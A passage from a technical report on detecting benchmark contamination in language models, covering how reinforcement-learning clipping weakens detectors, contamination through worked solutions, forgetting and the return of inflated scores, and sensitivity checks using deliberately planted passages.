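| AUC of LiRA | 0.891 | 0.801 |
| Average score of the contaminated model | 47.2% | 45.6% |
| Average score of a clean model | 38.4% | 40.5% |

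Wang and colleagues report that 7.1 points of score inflation remained, but they compare the final model with a clean one that had no reinforcement learning. Against a clean model with the same reinforcement learning, the inflation fell from 8.8 points to 5.0. The contaminated model's advantage therefore shrank along with the evidence of contamination, but it was still large. After a longer run of 156 steps, plain loss and Min-K% were close to chance at detecting contamination.

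The main cause of the change seems to be clipping, a rule that limits how far a single update can shift the model's probabilities. Without it, the AUC of plain loss fell by only 2.2 points instead of 14.2. Extra training alone doesn't explain the change, because four more passes of ordinary fine-tuning on clean data didn't hide the contamination. The paper also gives a mathematical argument that clipping narrows the gap between seen and unseen questions. The experiment without clipping is the better evidence, because the argument assumes reinforcement learning on the benchmark questions themselves, whereas the results above come from training on other questions.

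### Contamination through worked solutions

In a second experiment, the researchers contaminated four models that could already reason well, as the last step of training. They fine-tuned the models only on benchmark questions with step-by-step solutions (chain-of-thought fine-tuning). Average scores rose by 2.7 to 11.8 points. LiRA's AUC averaged only 0.587, and most of the other detectors did no better.

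The models' confidence rose about as much on the unseen half of each benchmark as on the seen half. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned the reasoning instead of memorizing particular solutions. If so, the detectors' negative results may have been partly correct, because there was little memorized text to find. But those results still couldn't show that the benchmark scores were free of contamination.

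An AUC of 0.587 is also more informative about a group of questions than about a single one. With 300 questions in each half, its standard error would be about 0.024, so the result would be clearly above chance. With 15 in each half, as for one year of AIME, the standard error would be about 0.11, and the same result would be indistinguishable from chance. If a developer had trained on the whole benchmark, there would be no unseen half to compare.

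### Scores that come back

A negative result can be correct even for a model that has seen the test data, because models forget. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, continued training four small models on 25 billion tokens, with five copies of two test sets mixed into the first 2 billion. The contaminated models' scores jumped, then returned to about the level of clean models. But a gap of zero at one stage of training doesn't guarantee a gap of zero later.

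The researchers next trained both groups on legitimate practice questions, using either fine-tuning or GRPO. The gap reappeared, usually at between 2 and 4 points. For GSM8K, the standard error of a difference between two models is up to 1.9 points if we treat their scores as independent, and this excludes variation between training runs. No single gap of this size is convincing, but similar gaps across most of the models and both test sets are harder to dismiss.

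After GRPO, the contaminated models also did better on GSMPlus, which the paper treats as a sign of more general learning. But GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K questions, so some of that gain could come from remembering the originals.

Anand suggests that something similar might explain why R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rarely restored MATH-500 problems, although its parent model restored more than half. The distilled model may have kept the benefit of contamination but lost the exact wording. However, neither of these post-training studies examined how distillation affects contamination already in the parent model.

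### Checking what a test can find

The best way to interpret a negative result is to run the same procedure on texts that the model is known to have memorized. The CopyShield experiment shows why. After fine-tuning, the model predicted 99.9% of the tokens in the five novels correctly. If errors were independent, it would have reproduced a 200-token continuation perfectly about 82% of the time. Given 150-token prompts, it did so for only 36 of 200 passages (18%), possibly because it had more context in training than the prompts supplied. Failure to reproduce a passage under this procedure is therefore weak evidence that the model has not memorized it.

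Simulations can't adequately replace such a check. Braun designed a test that looks for contamination in a model's internal activations instead of its output. In simulations, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one to two accuracy points. On real models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated, it detected no contamination at either number of copies tested. Its negative results on other models are therefore weak evidence that those models are uncontaminated. However, the deliberately contaminated models may have retained nothing to detect, since training on a text doesn't guarantee memorizing it.

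*Apertus* (2025) provides a stronger negative result. It describes two open models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, whose developers planted passages from Project Gutenberg in the training data up to 128 times. To reduce memorization, they used Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the training objective. Neither model's output resembled the passages more than a baseline did, even with prefixes of up to 5,000 tokens. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* detected strong recall of Gutenberg passages with the same number of copies, so this kind of test can work.

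The negative result applies only to word-for-word recall. A model could learn most of a passage's tokens and still diverge from the true text at the first token skipped in training. Suffix likelihood, or Chen and Shokri's count of wrongly ranked tokens, would be a better test for this partial memory.

A sensitivity check also allows a tester to put a number on a negative result. Suppose a procedure extracts none of 300 randomly chosen passages, and extracts 60% of passages known to be memorized. The 95% upper limit on the share memorized is then about:

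3 / (300 × 0.6) = 1.7%

Without the check, the tester could only say that the procedure would extract at most about 1% of such passages. The 1.7% limit also depends on the known passages being as easy to extract as any others the model has memorized. Passages that researchers plant many times or add in a final round of fine-tuning are probably easier to extract, which would make the true limit higher.
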